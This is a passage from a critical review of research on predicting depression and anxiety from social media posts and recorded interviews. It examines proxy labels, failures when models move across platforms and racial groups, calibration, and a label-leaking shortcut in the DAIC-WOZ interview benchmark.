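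People's statements that they have been diagnosed are probably more trustworthy than keywords, since few people would invent a diagnosis. But as Kelley and colleagues point out, people who announce a diagnosis in public are not hiding it, whereas screening is usually meant to find people whose condition nobody has noticed.

### Testing proxy-trained models on patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested proxy labels on people clinically diagnosed with schizophrenia. Researchers also use the same kinds of labels for depression and anxiety.

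The team built three models from Twitter data. For the first, they counted everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organization as having schizophrenia. For the second, they counted people who said they had a diagnosis, and for the third, only those whose statements psychiatrists judged genuine. They trained a fourth model on patients with a clinical diagnosis and healthy volunteers, then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 other healthy people.

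| Label used for training | People with the label | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organization | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| States a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| States a diagnosis, judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the best cross-validation result did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means that when a patient was paired with a healthy person, the healthy person scored higher 80% of the time. It flagged only 2 of the 20 patients but 5 of the 9 healthy people. The third model flagged 15 patients but also 8 of the 9 healthy people.

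The first model gave high weights to "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks". An organization's followers include clinicians, relatives and campaigners, and the model had apparently learned how people talk when they support a cause. Swearing counted against a schizophrenia classification, so the model missed a patient who swore a lot. The third model missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

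The figures are imprecise because the test included so few people. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.28 to 0.74 for the AUC of 0.51 and 0.67 to 0.97 for the AUC of 0.82. The interval for the AUC of 0.20 is about 0.01 to 0.39, so that failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison is also confounded by platform, because the three proxy models were trained on tweets, while 99% of the posts from the patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues considered the platforms equivalent because the embeddings of the patients' Facebook and Twitter posts had a cosine similarity of 0.98. But on a similar measure, the tweets of people who stated a diagnosis also scored 0.98 against the patients' posts, and the model trained on those tweets still failed. The change of platform may therefore account for part of the drop. It doesn't easily explain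 why the three proxy models performed so differently, since the change was the same for all three.

### Removing the word "anxiety"

Another way to check for circularity is to remove the telltale words. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) used 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit. Words for mental disorders appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others. The model used 13 features: six measures of sentiment, two of first-person pronouns, and five of structure, such as length and punctuation.

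The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 89.3%. After Utsa masked words such as "anxiety", "panic" and medication names and retrained the model, the score was 88.7%. Using pronouns alone gave a score of 87.0%. Utsa concludes that the model detects the self-focus of anxious people rather than keywords.

The masking test is weak, however, because none of the model's 13 features represents an individual word. Masking "anxiety" could therefore remove little from the model's input.

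The success of pronouns is also suspicious. In the meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman, pronoun use had a correlation of 0.13 with depression, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.57 for two groups of equal size. Pronouns are unlikely to be so much better at revealing anxiety. The more plausible explanation is that people go to an anxiety forum to describe their own problems and to r/AskReddit to ask other people questions. Someone with severe anxiety who posts a question on r/AskReddit would count as a non-case.

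Utsa also put all of each author's posts in either the training data or the test data. Splitting by post instead raised the F1 score by only about 0.7 percentage points, to 90%. But writers in the anxiety forums averaged fewer than two posts each, so a model had little chance to recognize them under either split. The control posts had no consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how reliably they could be grouped by author.

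Utsa also checked the features in interviews of 35 people, and 9 of the 12 usable features differed in the same direction as on Reddit. If the features were independent and the directions random, 9 or more would agree about 7% of the time. The interviews came with PHQ-8 scores, which measure depression, so this check could not confirm that the model detects anxiety in particular.

Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, ran a more demanding test. Their models read the actual words and had to distinguish posts in an anxiety forum from posts in forums on depression, bipolar disorder and suicide. This makes the general topic of mental health less of a giveaway. The researchers then deleted the names of the conditions from the test posts. These are the F1 scores for anxiety:

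| Model | Original posts | Names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| BERT, an older language model, trained on the forums | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, trained on the forums | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model, without such training | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Every model got worse, and the one that had not trained on the forums declined the least. Huynh and Pham suggest that models come to rely on the name of a condition when they are trained on posts that so often include it. The drops may overstate this reliance, because the trained models had learned from complete posts but were tested on posts with words missing. But people who have not yet named their condition would also write without those words, and they are the people it is most important for an early-warning system to find.

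### More text and better models

Tweets may contain more information about depression than Kelley and colleagues' result suggests, because some participants had written very little. The median was 6,432 words, but some had written as few as 43. When the team raised the minimum to 500 words while keeping the number of participants constant, R² rose from 0.010 to 0.034. The increase was erratic, with an R² of −0.001 at a minimum of 200 words and 0.044 at 400. In a separate analysis, R² was 0.043 for the quarter of participants with the most posts and negative for the two quarters with the fewest.

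More text per person therefore probably helps, but these gains are small. If half of the variation in the text-based scores is noise, then by the formula for reliability, removing all of it would raise the correlation with depression from 0.16 to 0.16 / √0.5 = 0.23. That would still explain only about 5% of the variance in depression scores. Heavy users are also unusual, so a model that works for them may not work for others.

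The questionnaire asked about current symptoms, while the tweets covered a whole year. Kelley and colleagues doubt that this mismatch matters much. In a companion study, *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics*, Kelley and Gillan (2022) compared the tweets of 286 people during and outside self-reported depressive episodes. None of the nine word categories they examined differed significantly in average frequency, which suggests that a closer match in time would not have improved predictions from word counts much.

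Language models might get more information from the same tweets than LIWC does, because they use context. Embeddings did better than older features in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, but half of the models it covered had samples of 110 people or fewer, and most did not use social media. Other researchers can't simply run a language model on Kelley and colleagues' tweets, because the team doesn't share the original text, which could identify the participants.

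Weak predictors can still be useful in research on groups. Kelley and colleagues note that adverse childhood experiences, a well-established risk factor, predict mental health problems at age 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. To show that language models can do more with tweets, researchers would have to improve on predictions from age and gender, and measure anxiety as well as depression. Without a measure of anxiety, a model that had only got better at detecting general distress could appear to have got better at detecting depression.

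## Models moved to another platform or another group of people

Kelley and colleagues tested their model on people who were not in the training data but who came from the same sample, used the same platform and filled in the same questionnaires. In practice, at least one of these usually changes. A model trained on long forum posts may be used on tweets, or a model trained on mostly White users may be used on Black ones. Developers often don't check how well the model works after such a change. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of screening for depression from speech and text, found that only 4 of 10 studies had tested their models on data from another source.

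### From long posts to short comments

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained several small, older language models on 35,556 social media posts from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. Each post had one of four labels: normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They tested the models on 7,620 other posts from the same collection, then on 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. The table shows the AUC for three of the models:

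| Label | Same source | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.99 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Anxiety | 0.99 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Stress | 0.97 | 0.62–0.73 | 0.52–0.54 |

(The table leaves out a fourth model, whose developers had already trained it on the same collection of Reddit comments.)

Averaged over all four labels, the AUC fell from 0.98 to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter. On Reddit, the models labeled 75% to 77% of the comments correctly. But judging by the reported F1 scores, about 81% of the comments were normal, so labeling every comment normal would have been more accurate. On Twitter, the models labeled 41% to 46% of the tweets correctly, and labeling every tweet normal would have been right 44% of the time. Sensitivity for depression also fell sharply. For BERT, it was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on the original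 source, so it was at most 17%.

### Repairing the probabilities but not the ranking

The models' probabilities were also far too high. Pall and Yadav sorted the predictions into ten groups by the probability that the model gave its chosen label, compared each group's average probability with its share of correct labels, and averaged the gaps. This calibration error was 0.06 on the original source, 0.21 to 0.23 on Reddit and 0.51 to 0.54 on Twitter. An error of 0.51 with an accuracy of 46% implies that the model gave its chosen labels an average probability of about 97%.

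A simple correction, temperature scaling, works on the raw scores that a model produces before it calculates probabilities. If z is the raw score for a label, then

probability of the label = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all labels).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a tweet gets raw scores of 6 for normal, 1 for depression and 0 for both anxiety and stress. Raising T from 1 to 8 lowers the probability of "normal" from 99% to 40%.

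Pall and Yadav used a tenth of the labeled texts from each new platform, 625 comments and 286 tweets, to find the best temperature for each model. Across all four models and both platforms, the average calibration error on the remaining texts fell from 0.36 to 0.04.

The AUC barely changed, because every text's scores are divided by the same number. The most probable label stays the same ("normal" in the example, now at 40%), so the model makes exactly as many mistakes as before. If one text had a higher probability of depression than another, it nearly always still does. The order can shift slightly because there are four labels (with two it couldn't change), and the AUC changed by at most 0.03. A well-calibrated model can therefore still be useless. A program that gave every tweet a 30% probability of depression would be perfectly calibrated on this dataset, because 30% of the tweets had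 that label, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Temperature scaling uses the new labels to adjust a single number. Pall and Yadav also used the same 625 comments and 286 tweets to continue training the models, which adjusts all of their weights. This improved the AUC a great deal:

| Model | Reddit, before | Reddit, after | Twitter, before | Twitter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
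| RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

These figures come from one training run per model, so they are approximate. Pall and Yadav don't report results for a model trained only on the 286 tweets, so it is unclear how much the original 35,556 posts still contributed.

### How much of the fall comes from the labels

The Reddit comments and tweets came from two collections for research on emotion recognition, and were tagged with emotions such as "sadness" and "joy" rather than with depression, anxiety or stress. Pall and Yadav converted the tags. On Reddit, they counted sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment as depression; fear and nervousness as anxiety; anger and annoyance as stress; and nearly everything else as normal.

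A comment by someone annoyed with a referee would therefore count as stress. A model trained on posts about being overwhelmed might reasonably classify it as normal, and the test would record an error. The worst results, for stress on Twitter, fit this explanation because the label there meant anger.

Pall and Yadav argue that the label conversion did not cause the fall, because the AUC dropped about as much when they merged some of the categories. But every version of this check kept the emotion tags, and if annoyance is a poor stand-in for stress, merging stress with anxiety doesn't make it a better one. Two of the four versions also have identical results for every model on both platforms, although one is supposed to have two categories and the other three, so one of them may be a duplicate. Pall and Yadav acknowledge that fully separating the two causes would require clinical labels on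 the new texts.

The texts also differed in length. The original posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. The models used only about the first 50 words of a long post, but that is still much more than a typical comment contains.

Further training raised the average AUC on Reddit from 0.65 to 0.84 without making the comments any longer. As a rough estimate, length can therefore explain at most the remaining gap to 0.98, which is less than half of the original fall. The rest of the fall must come from things a model can learn from 625 examples, such as the platform's vocabulary or the fact that annoyance now counts as stress. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa's rise to 0.96 on Twitter suggests that the labels mattered a lot. Its developers had already trained it to recognize emotions, so it may have needed to learn little more than the new labels for them.

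### Transfer between datasets with closer labels

Models also perform worse on a new platform when the labels are closer to depression. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (*Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, 2020) tested depression classifiers across several platforms and found a substantial loss in performance, as well as confounding factors that can make a model look better than it is. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* also reports a consistent drop, using depression labels on Reddit, Twitter and Facebook.

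Changing platform isn't even necessary. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, moved models between three datasets that all came from Reddit:

- **RSDD** has about 9,000 people who said they had a depression diagnosis and 107,000 others. It leaves out posts from mental health forums.
- **eRisk** also relies on people's own statements, with 214 depressed people and 1,493 others, but keeps the posts from mental health forums.
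- **TRT** compares 6,805 members of a depression forum with 57,155 people from r/AskReddit.

The team suspected that ordinary models learn shortcuts, such as the topics that people discuss on r/AskReddit, so they built a model that could use only signs of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. They wrote search patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and removed matches that were negated, hypothetical or about somebody else. They then trained a classifier for each symptom on the remaining posts. The classifiers scored up to 400 posts per person, and a final model used only these scores to classify the person as depressed or not.

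Each cell of the table gives the AUC of an unrestricted BERT model, followed by that of the symptom model:

| Trained on | Tested on TRT | Tested on RSDD | Tested on eRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| RSDD | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| eRisk | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.87 |

A BERT model trained on TRT had an AUC of 0.98 on TRT but only 0.66 on RSDD. A BERT model trained on RSDD reached only 0.86 on RSDD, so RSDD is a harder test. That accounts for 0.12 of the 0.32 fall, and the other 0.20 comes from training on different data.

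In the six tests on a different dataset, the symptom restriction helped slightly, with an average AUC of 0.83 for the symptom model and 0.80 for BERT. On the dataset used for training, BERT was ahead by 0.93 to 0.88. Most of the symptom model's advantage came from two of the six transfers, and it did worse than BERT in one. When Nguyen and colleagues added a tenth input that could learn any useful pattern, the AUC for training on TRT and testing on RSDD dropped from 0.78 to 0.59. The same input improved results on TRT itself, so the drop supports their suspicion about shortcuts.

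The symptom classifiers were far from perfect, with F1 scores on 900 hand-labeled posts ranging from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. A typical error was treating "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom. More accurate classifiers might therefore transfer better.

All three datasets still used proxy labels, and people who announce a diagnosis or join a depression forum are especially likely to write about symptoms. The results therefore don't show that the symptom model would work on patients, the group on which Ernala and colleagues' proxy-trained models failed.

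### Facebook posts and medical records

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used diagnoses that doctors had recorded. The team approached 11,224 patients in an American emergency department, and 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media posts. Of those, 1,175 could log in to Facebook, and 114 of these had a depression diagnosis and had written at least 500 words before it first appeared in their records. The team compared each of the 114 with five patients who had no such diagnosis, using only posts written before the date of the depressed patient's first recorded diagnosis. The final sample was 683 people.

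A model based on words, two-word phrases and topics had an AUC of 0.69, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.75. A model based only on age, gender and race had an AUC of 0.57. For 307 people with enough text in each period, posts from the six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. Only 56 of these people were depressed, so this is not clearly better than 0.69. Posts from three to nine months before the diagnosis gave 0.62.

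The team concluded that the model roughly matched screening questionnaires, but their participants didn't fill in any. The questionnaire figures came from another study, which had compared questionnaires with insurance claims in 1,551 older adults, whereas the Facebook users were 30 on average. Medical records are also a poor standard for judging a questionnaire, because a correct result is counted as wrong if the person's depression was never diagnosed. Judged against careful interviews, the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, far better than a model with an AUC of 0.69 can achieve.

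Because the diagnoses came from medical records, the model may also have partly predicted who would be examined. The topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. But people who see doctors often for any reason also have more chances to be diagnosed with it.

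*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* extended the approach to 21 groups of conditions in 999 patients. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographics for 18 of them, and worked particularly well for anxiety, depression, psychosis and diabetes. Because the posts helped predict diabetes, they must contain a good deal of information about people's health and circumstances besides their mood. A model could use this information to predict depression without detecting much that is specific to depression.

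### Black and White participants

About 70% of Eichstaedt and colleagues' patients were Black, but the team did not report the model's accuracy separately by race. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, designed a study to make that comparison. They recruited 868 Americans who filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. Half were Black and half were White, and the team matched the two groups on age and gender. They trained one model on each group, with similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. These are the correlations with PHQ-9 scores:

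| Model | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics, trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT embeddings, trained on White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT embeddings, trained on Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

With 434 people in each group, the 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.39 and 0.04 to 0.22 for the correlation of 0.13, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained on White participants explained 15% of the variance among White people and less than 2% among Black people.

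Unequal representation in training data is a common explanation for such gaps, and the usual remedy is to add people from the neglected group. Here, training only on Black participants didn't help. A much larger sample might still help, since a few hundred people is a small sample for a model with thousands of possible words.

Some well-known markers of depression were linked to it in only one group. More severe depression went with more use of "I" among White participants but not among Black participants. Black participants used the word more on average than White participants, and their use varied about as much, so rare or uniform use doesn't explain the missing link. Of 23 topics about negative emotions that were linked to depression in the whole sample, five were linked to it only among White participants. These covered not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, despair, and feeling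 shy and misunderstood. For the other 18, the link did not differ significantly by race.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. Facebook posts are too narrow a basis for the first suggestion. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that people who face prejudice may avoid revealing depression in public and discuss it in private messages or therapy. Eichstaedt and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a complete absence of signs, because their sample was 70% Black and an overall AUC of 0.69 would be difficult to reach if the model had been close to guessing for Black patients. However, their outcome was a recorded diagnosis, which depends on seeking and receiving care as well as on symptoms.

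Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, points out that the model trained on Black participants did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13), although models usually work best on the kind of people they were trained on. Wang considers this a reason to doubt the results. But with 434 people per group, a difference of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference could also be real if a few general markers, such as words for sadness, are more closely tied to depression in White people's posts.

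Wang also objects that the team used BERT only to produce embeddings, when training BERT itself on the task usually works better. Today's language models are much stronger than BERT and might detect signs that these methods missed. They may not close the gap, however, because a better model can bring larger gains for White people than for Black people. The finding also needs replication, and a later study, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, still describes it as emerging evidence.

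There is less evidence about other groups. Eichstaedt and colleagues looked for language markers separately by gender, but only about 15 of the 114 depressed patients were male, which was too few to find any.

### Testing a model on new people

A clinic or university that wants to use such a model needs texts from the people it plans to assess, and questionnaire or interview results from around the same time. Texts are getting harder to collect from social media because Twitter and Reddit have changed their terms and limited access to their data, as *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) notes. But an institution can ask its own patients or students for consent. The texts should be of the same kind and length as those the model will be used on.

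A model can do well overall but fail in one group, so the institution should calculate the AUC or correlation separately for each large group. This takes more people than a single overall test. If a model detects 75% of the depressed people in a group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 84% with 100 depressed people but 53% to 97% with 15. A group with a narrow range of questionnaire scores, or with little text per person, will tend to have a lower correlation for that reason alone, so the institution should also compare the groups' score ranges and amounts of text.

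The average estimate for each group also needs to be compared with that group's average questionnaire score. Black participants in Rai and colleagues' study used "I" more whether or not they were depressed. A model that uses the word as a sign of depression could therefore overestimate the average level of depression among Black people and also fail to distinguish those who are depressed from those who are not. Recalibrating the model for each group could correct the average but would not improve the ranking of people within the group.

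Comparing a text model with a prediction from age and gender alone shows whether the text adds anything. In *Head versus heart*, another study of Facebook users, predictions from age and gender correlated with depression at 0.25, compared with 0.31 for BERT and 0.32 for BERT, age and gender combined. A model that looks useful in a mixed population may therefore add little among female students of the same age, for example.

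If the model does badly, the institution can use some of its labeled texts to recalibrate or retrain it, but should keep the rest for a final test. The test also goes out of date as vocabulary and people's circumstances change, and labels can too. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that many datasets attach a single self-reported diagnosis to text from a much longer period, during which the person may have recovered.

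## Recorded interviews and the shortcut in a common benchmark

Recorded interviews are closer to what a clinic would have than social media posts are. Everyone answers similar questions, and researchers can also give each person a questionnaire. The best-known collection, DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz), contains 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes with American veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated figure on a screen. A hidden person in another room (the "wizard") chose what she said from 191 prompts, such as questions about sleep, "uh huh" and requests to say more. Each interview comes with a transcript and the participant's PHQ-8 score, which runs from 0 to 24. A later extension, E-DAIC, brought the total to 275 interviews and used a version of Ellie that ran without an operator.

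Both collections became standard tests through research competitions, in 2016 and 2019. Both have fixed sets of training, development and test interviews, so teams can compare their results directly, and few other collections of this kind are open to researchers. In the review by Fisher and colleagues, 73 of 129 results came from DAIC-WOZ or related collections. Accuracies for labeling people as depressed or not range from 40% to 100% in the review's table, even though the interviews are the same.

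DAIC-WOZ has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for the final test. The competition's organizers withheld the test labels, so many papers report results on the 35 development interviews, which include only 12 depressed participants.

### Scoring well without the participant's words

Models given both sides of the conversation tended to do better on DAIC-WOZ than models given only the participant's side. Their developers thought Ellie's questions supplied useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the questions revealed whether the participant was depressed. They trained two types of model separately on the participants' words and on Ellie's prompts. One was Longformer, a BERT-like model that can process long documents. The other was a graph network, which links words to each other and to the interviews they occur in, and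 learns how strongly each word is associated with depression.

The table shows the F1 score averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. The two groups' separate F1 scores are enough to work out how many of the 35 people each model got wrong.

| Model | Text used | Average F1 | People misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 5 |
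| Longformer | Both | 0.79 | 6 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | Both | 0.90 | 3 |

("Both" means that a person counted as depressed only if the two versions of the model agreed. Calling nobody depressed would give an F1 of 0.40 and 12 errors.)

The 0.90 was the highest score anyone had reported on DAIC-WOZ using text alone. The differences between the graph networks amount to one or two people, so their order means little. But a model that was given none of the participants' words classified 31 of 35 people correctly, which is far too many to explain by chance.

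Ellie's follow-up questions explain this. She might ask a participant, "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" If the answer was yes, she then asked how long ago that was, whether the person still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. A model can't learn much from the first question, because people with and without depression both hear it, but the follow-ups reveal that the participant said yes. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined, the graph network relied on four of Ellie's questions, and the one about having a diagnosis was not among them.

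These questions come late in the interview. When Longformer was given only the second half of Ellie's prompts, its F1 was 0.84, the same as for the full set. With only the first half, it was 0.60. The scores were closer for the participants' own words, at 0.67 for the first half and 0.73 for the second.

The shortcut is partly legitimate, since a past diagnosis does make current depression more likely. But a clinic could learn about past diagnoses by asking one question. The shortcut also doesn't work on a diary or an email, which contains no questions from Ellie, and it would tend to miss depressed people who have never had a diagnosis.

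Leaving out Ellie's prompts probably doesn't remove the shortcut completely. People who answer a question about therapy tend to mention therapists, and a model can learn to use that word in their answers. Some of the interviewer's speech may also remain in transcripts that are supposed to exclude it. According to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), E-DAIC's official transcripts cover only the participant. But *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program that tells speakers apart, and the program attributed a median of 8% of the turns in each interview to the interviewer, and up to 37% in some.

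### What remains on the test interviews

The scores of 0.72 and 0.85 for participants' words are probably too high, because the team appears to have tuned the models on the same 35 people. Watawana and colleagues also tested such models on the 47 test interviews:

| Model | Text used | F1, development | F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |
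| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |

With the participants' words alone, F1 was 0.59 to 0.68, compared with about 0.4 for calling nobody depressed. The best model on the development interviews was not the best on the test interviews. The shortcut also helped less on the test interviews, where Longformer did worse with it than with the participants' words. Even on the development interviews, the shortcut was less reliable than it had first seemed, since Longformer scored 0.73 from Ellie's prompts this time and 0.84 in the earlier study.

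Watawana and colleagues found the same problem without Ellie, in an Italian collection of 116 interviews whose interviewers were told to say as little as possible. Longformer reached an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. Either the interviewers must have spoken differently to patients and to healthy people, or the automatic transcription introduced some difference between the two groups' transcripts.

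### How far off the estimated scores are

Many teams estimate the PHQ-8 score itself. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), citing work by Schmidt and colleagues, reports a mean error of 3.55 to 3.85 points for the strongest text-only models on the two collections. Fisher and colleagues list a few lower figures, such as 3.34 for a 2016 model, but Burdisso and colleagues report that this model also used Ellie's prompts.

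Whether 3.55 points is good depends on how much people's scores differ. Some models that Tang and colleagues trained on only the sound or only the video of the E-DAIC interviews gave nearly everyone the average score. Their root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily than a plain average does, was 6.4 points. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to a mean error of about 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.1 points. The strongest text-only models' errors are therefore roughly 25% to 30% smaller than those from always guessing the average.

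Tang and colleagues' own model has since improved on this. Using only text, with the interviewer's speech removed, it had a mean error of 3.36 points and a root mean square error of 4.08. The latter is 36% below 6.4, which corresponds to explaining about 59% of the variance. Adding sound and video made almost no difference.

The test group had only 56 people, though, and results depended heavily on who was in it. For the version with text, sound and video, the AUC was 0.89 on the test interviews but 0.76 on the 56 development interviews. The estimates were also too close to the average. With the standard cut-off of 10, the model missed 10 of the 21 people in the test group who had screened positive on the questionnaire. Three of the people it missed had questionnaire scores between 16 and 19.

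### The same interview, 880 ratings

Today's language models can rate an interview without any training on the benchmark, but someone still has to choose a model, word the request and decide how to turn the answer into a score. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, measured how much these choices affect the ratings. Lin created 880 "raters" by combining 11 open models, five wordings of the request, two versions of the transcript (with and without the interviewer), two ways of reading the answers and four ways of building the score. Each rater rated all 189 interviews.

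The median AUC was 0.75, but it was only 0.59 when the models received just the interviewer's speech. The shortcut was therefore of little use to models that had not learned it from these interviews.

The raters often disagreed about individuals, even though an AUC of 0.75 sounds respectable. Two randomly chosen raters, both with an AUC of at least 0.70, gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants on average, mainly because some raters gave higher scores overall than others. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, for example, had nearly identical AUCs in their typical set-ups, 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 people in total and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

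Choices unrelated to depression also had large effects. In some set-ups, the models answered with letters, where A meant "not at all". Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

Lin then used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to set a separate cut-off for each rater. This reduced disagreement from 40% to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. But about 30% of participants had screened positive, so calling nobody depressed would have been right about 70% of the time. Even when every rater had to flag the same number of people, they disagreed on 18% of participants. A clinic that switched to another model with the same AUC would therefore flag some different people.

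The ratings were not specific to depression either. Only 4% of the raters gave ratings that tracked PHQ-8 scores significantly more closely than post-traumatic stress scores. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 among these participants, so the collection is a poor test of whether any model can tell the two conditions apart.

### Anxiety, depression and stress in one study

Few studies of DAIC-WOZ look at anxiety. Arcan and Niland (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, covered all three states, but only the depression labels came from a questionnaire about the state being labelled. For depression and anxiety, they used interviews with 142 participants and removed Ellie's prompts. They had no anxiety scores, so they inferred them with a published method, apparently from the depression scores. A model that matches such labels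 may not be detecting anxiety. For stress, they used separate Reddit posts and tweets. Posts from r/Stressed and r/Depression counted as stressed, and posts from r/Happy and r/Wholesome as not stressed.

The researchers cut the interviews into passages of up to 50 words and labeled each passage with its speaker's scores, from 0 to 3, on two anxiety items and two depression items. Many passages can't reveal these scores. For example, one of the passages labeled with the most severe depression is about a family going out for Hawaiian food.

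They trained several small language models on these passages, and also asked two larger models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (both now old), to rate each passage without such training. The table gives the F1 score, weighted by how common each answer is, followed by the AUC:

| Item | Distil-RoBERTa, trained | Llama 3 8B, prompted | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.51 |
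| Worry | 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
| Low mood | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.52 |
| Loss of interest | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.50 |

The prompted models performed close to chance, possibly in part because of the prompts. For loss of interest, the prompt used for these figures called for a rating of interest in previously enjoyed activities, so a high rating would mean the opposite of a high questionnaire score. Two longer prompts did even worse. With them, Llama's precision was almost exactly the square of its accuracy on every item, as happens when a model gives every passage the same answer.

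Training helped more than rewording the prompts, but less than the F1 scores suggest. Distil-RoBERTa had its highest F1 on worry, where it was right 70% of the time, but giving every passage the most common score would have been right 67% of the time. Arcan and Niland also combined the four items into a yes-or-no label for moderate or severe distress. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on this task raised its F1 from 0.55 to 0.78 and its AUC from 0.57 to 0.63. Distil-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.82 and an accuracy of 85%. The other reported figures imply that only about 15% of passages were positive, so answering "no" every time would have been just as accurate. They also imply that Distil-RoBERTa found about a fifth of the positive passages.

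Finally, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write messages as if from depressed, stressed and other people, and added these to the training data. For depression, F1 was 0.792 without the added messages and between 0.776 and 0.790 with them, whether they added 10,000 or a million. For stress, F1 fell from 0.904 to between 0.860 and 0.884. The high stress scores are also much less impressive than they look, because a model can tell r/Stressed posts from r/Happy posts mostly by topic.

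The abstract presents the 0.884 for stress as a success for artificial data, although the model did better without that data. It also reports F1 scores of 0.883 for worry and up to 0.891 for depression, but the highest values in the paper's item-by-item results are 0.68 and 0.56, respectively.

### Reading the pooled figures

Meta-analyses are supposed to even out the peculiarities of single studies. Three of them give fairly encouraging averages:

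| Meta-analysis | Texts | Studies pooled | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Interviews, messages, answers to questions | 43 | Accuracy 0.80 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixed, questionnaire or clinical labels only | 11 (15 models) | r = 0.61 |
| Phiri and colleagues | Social media | 36 | r = 0.63 |

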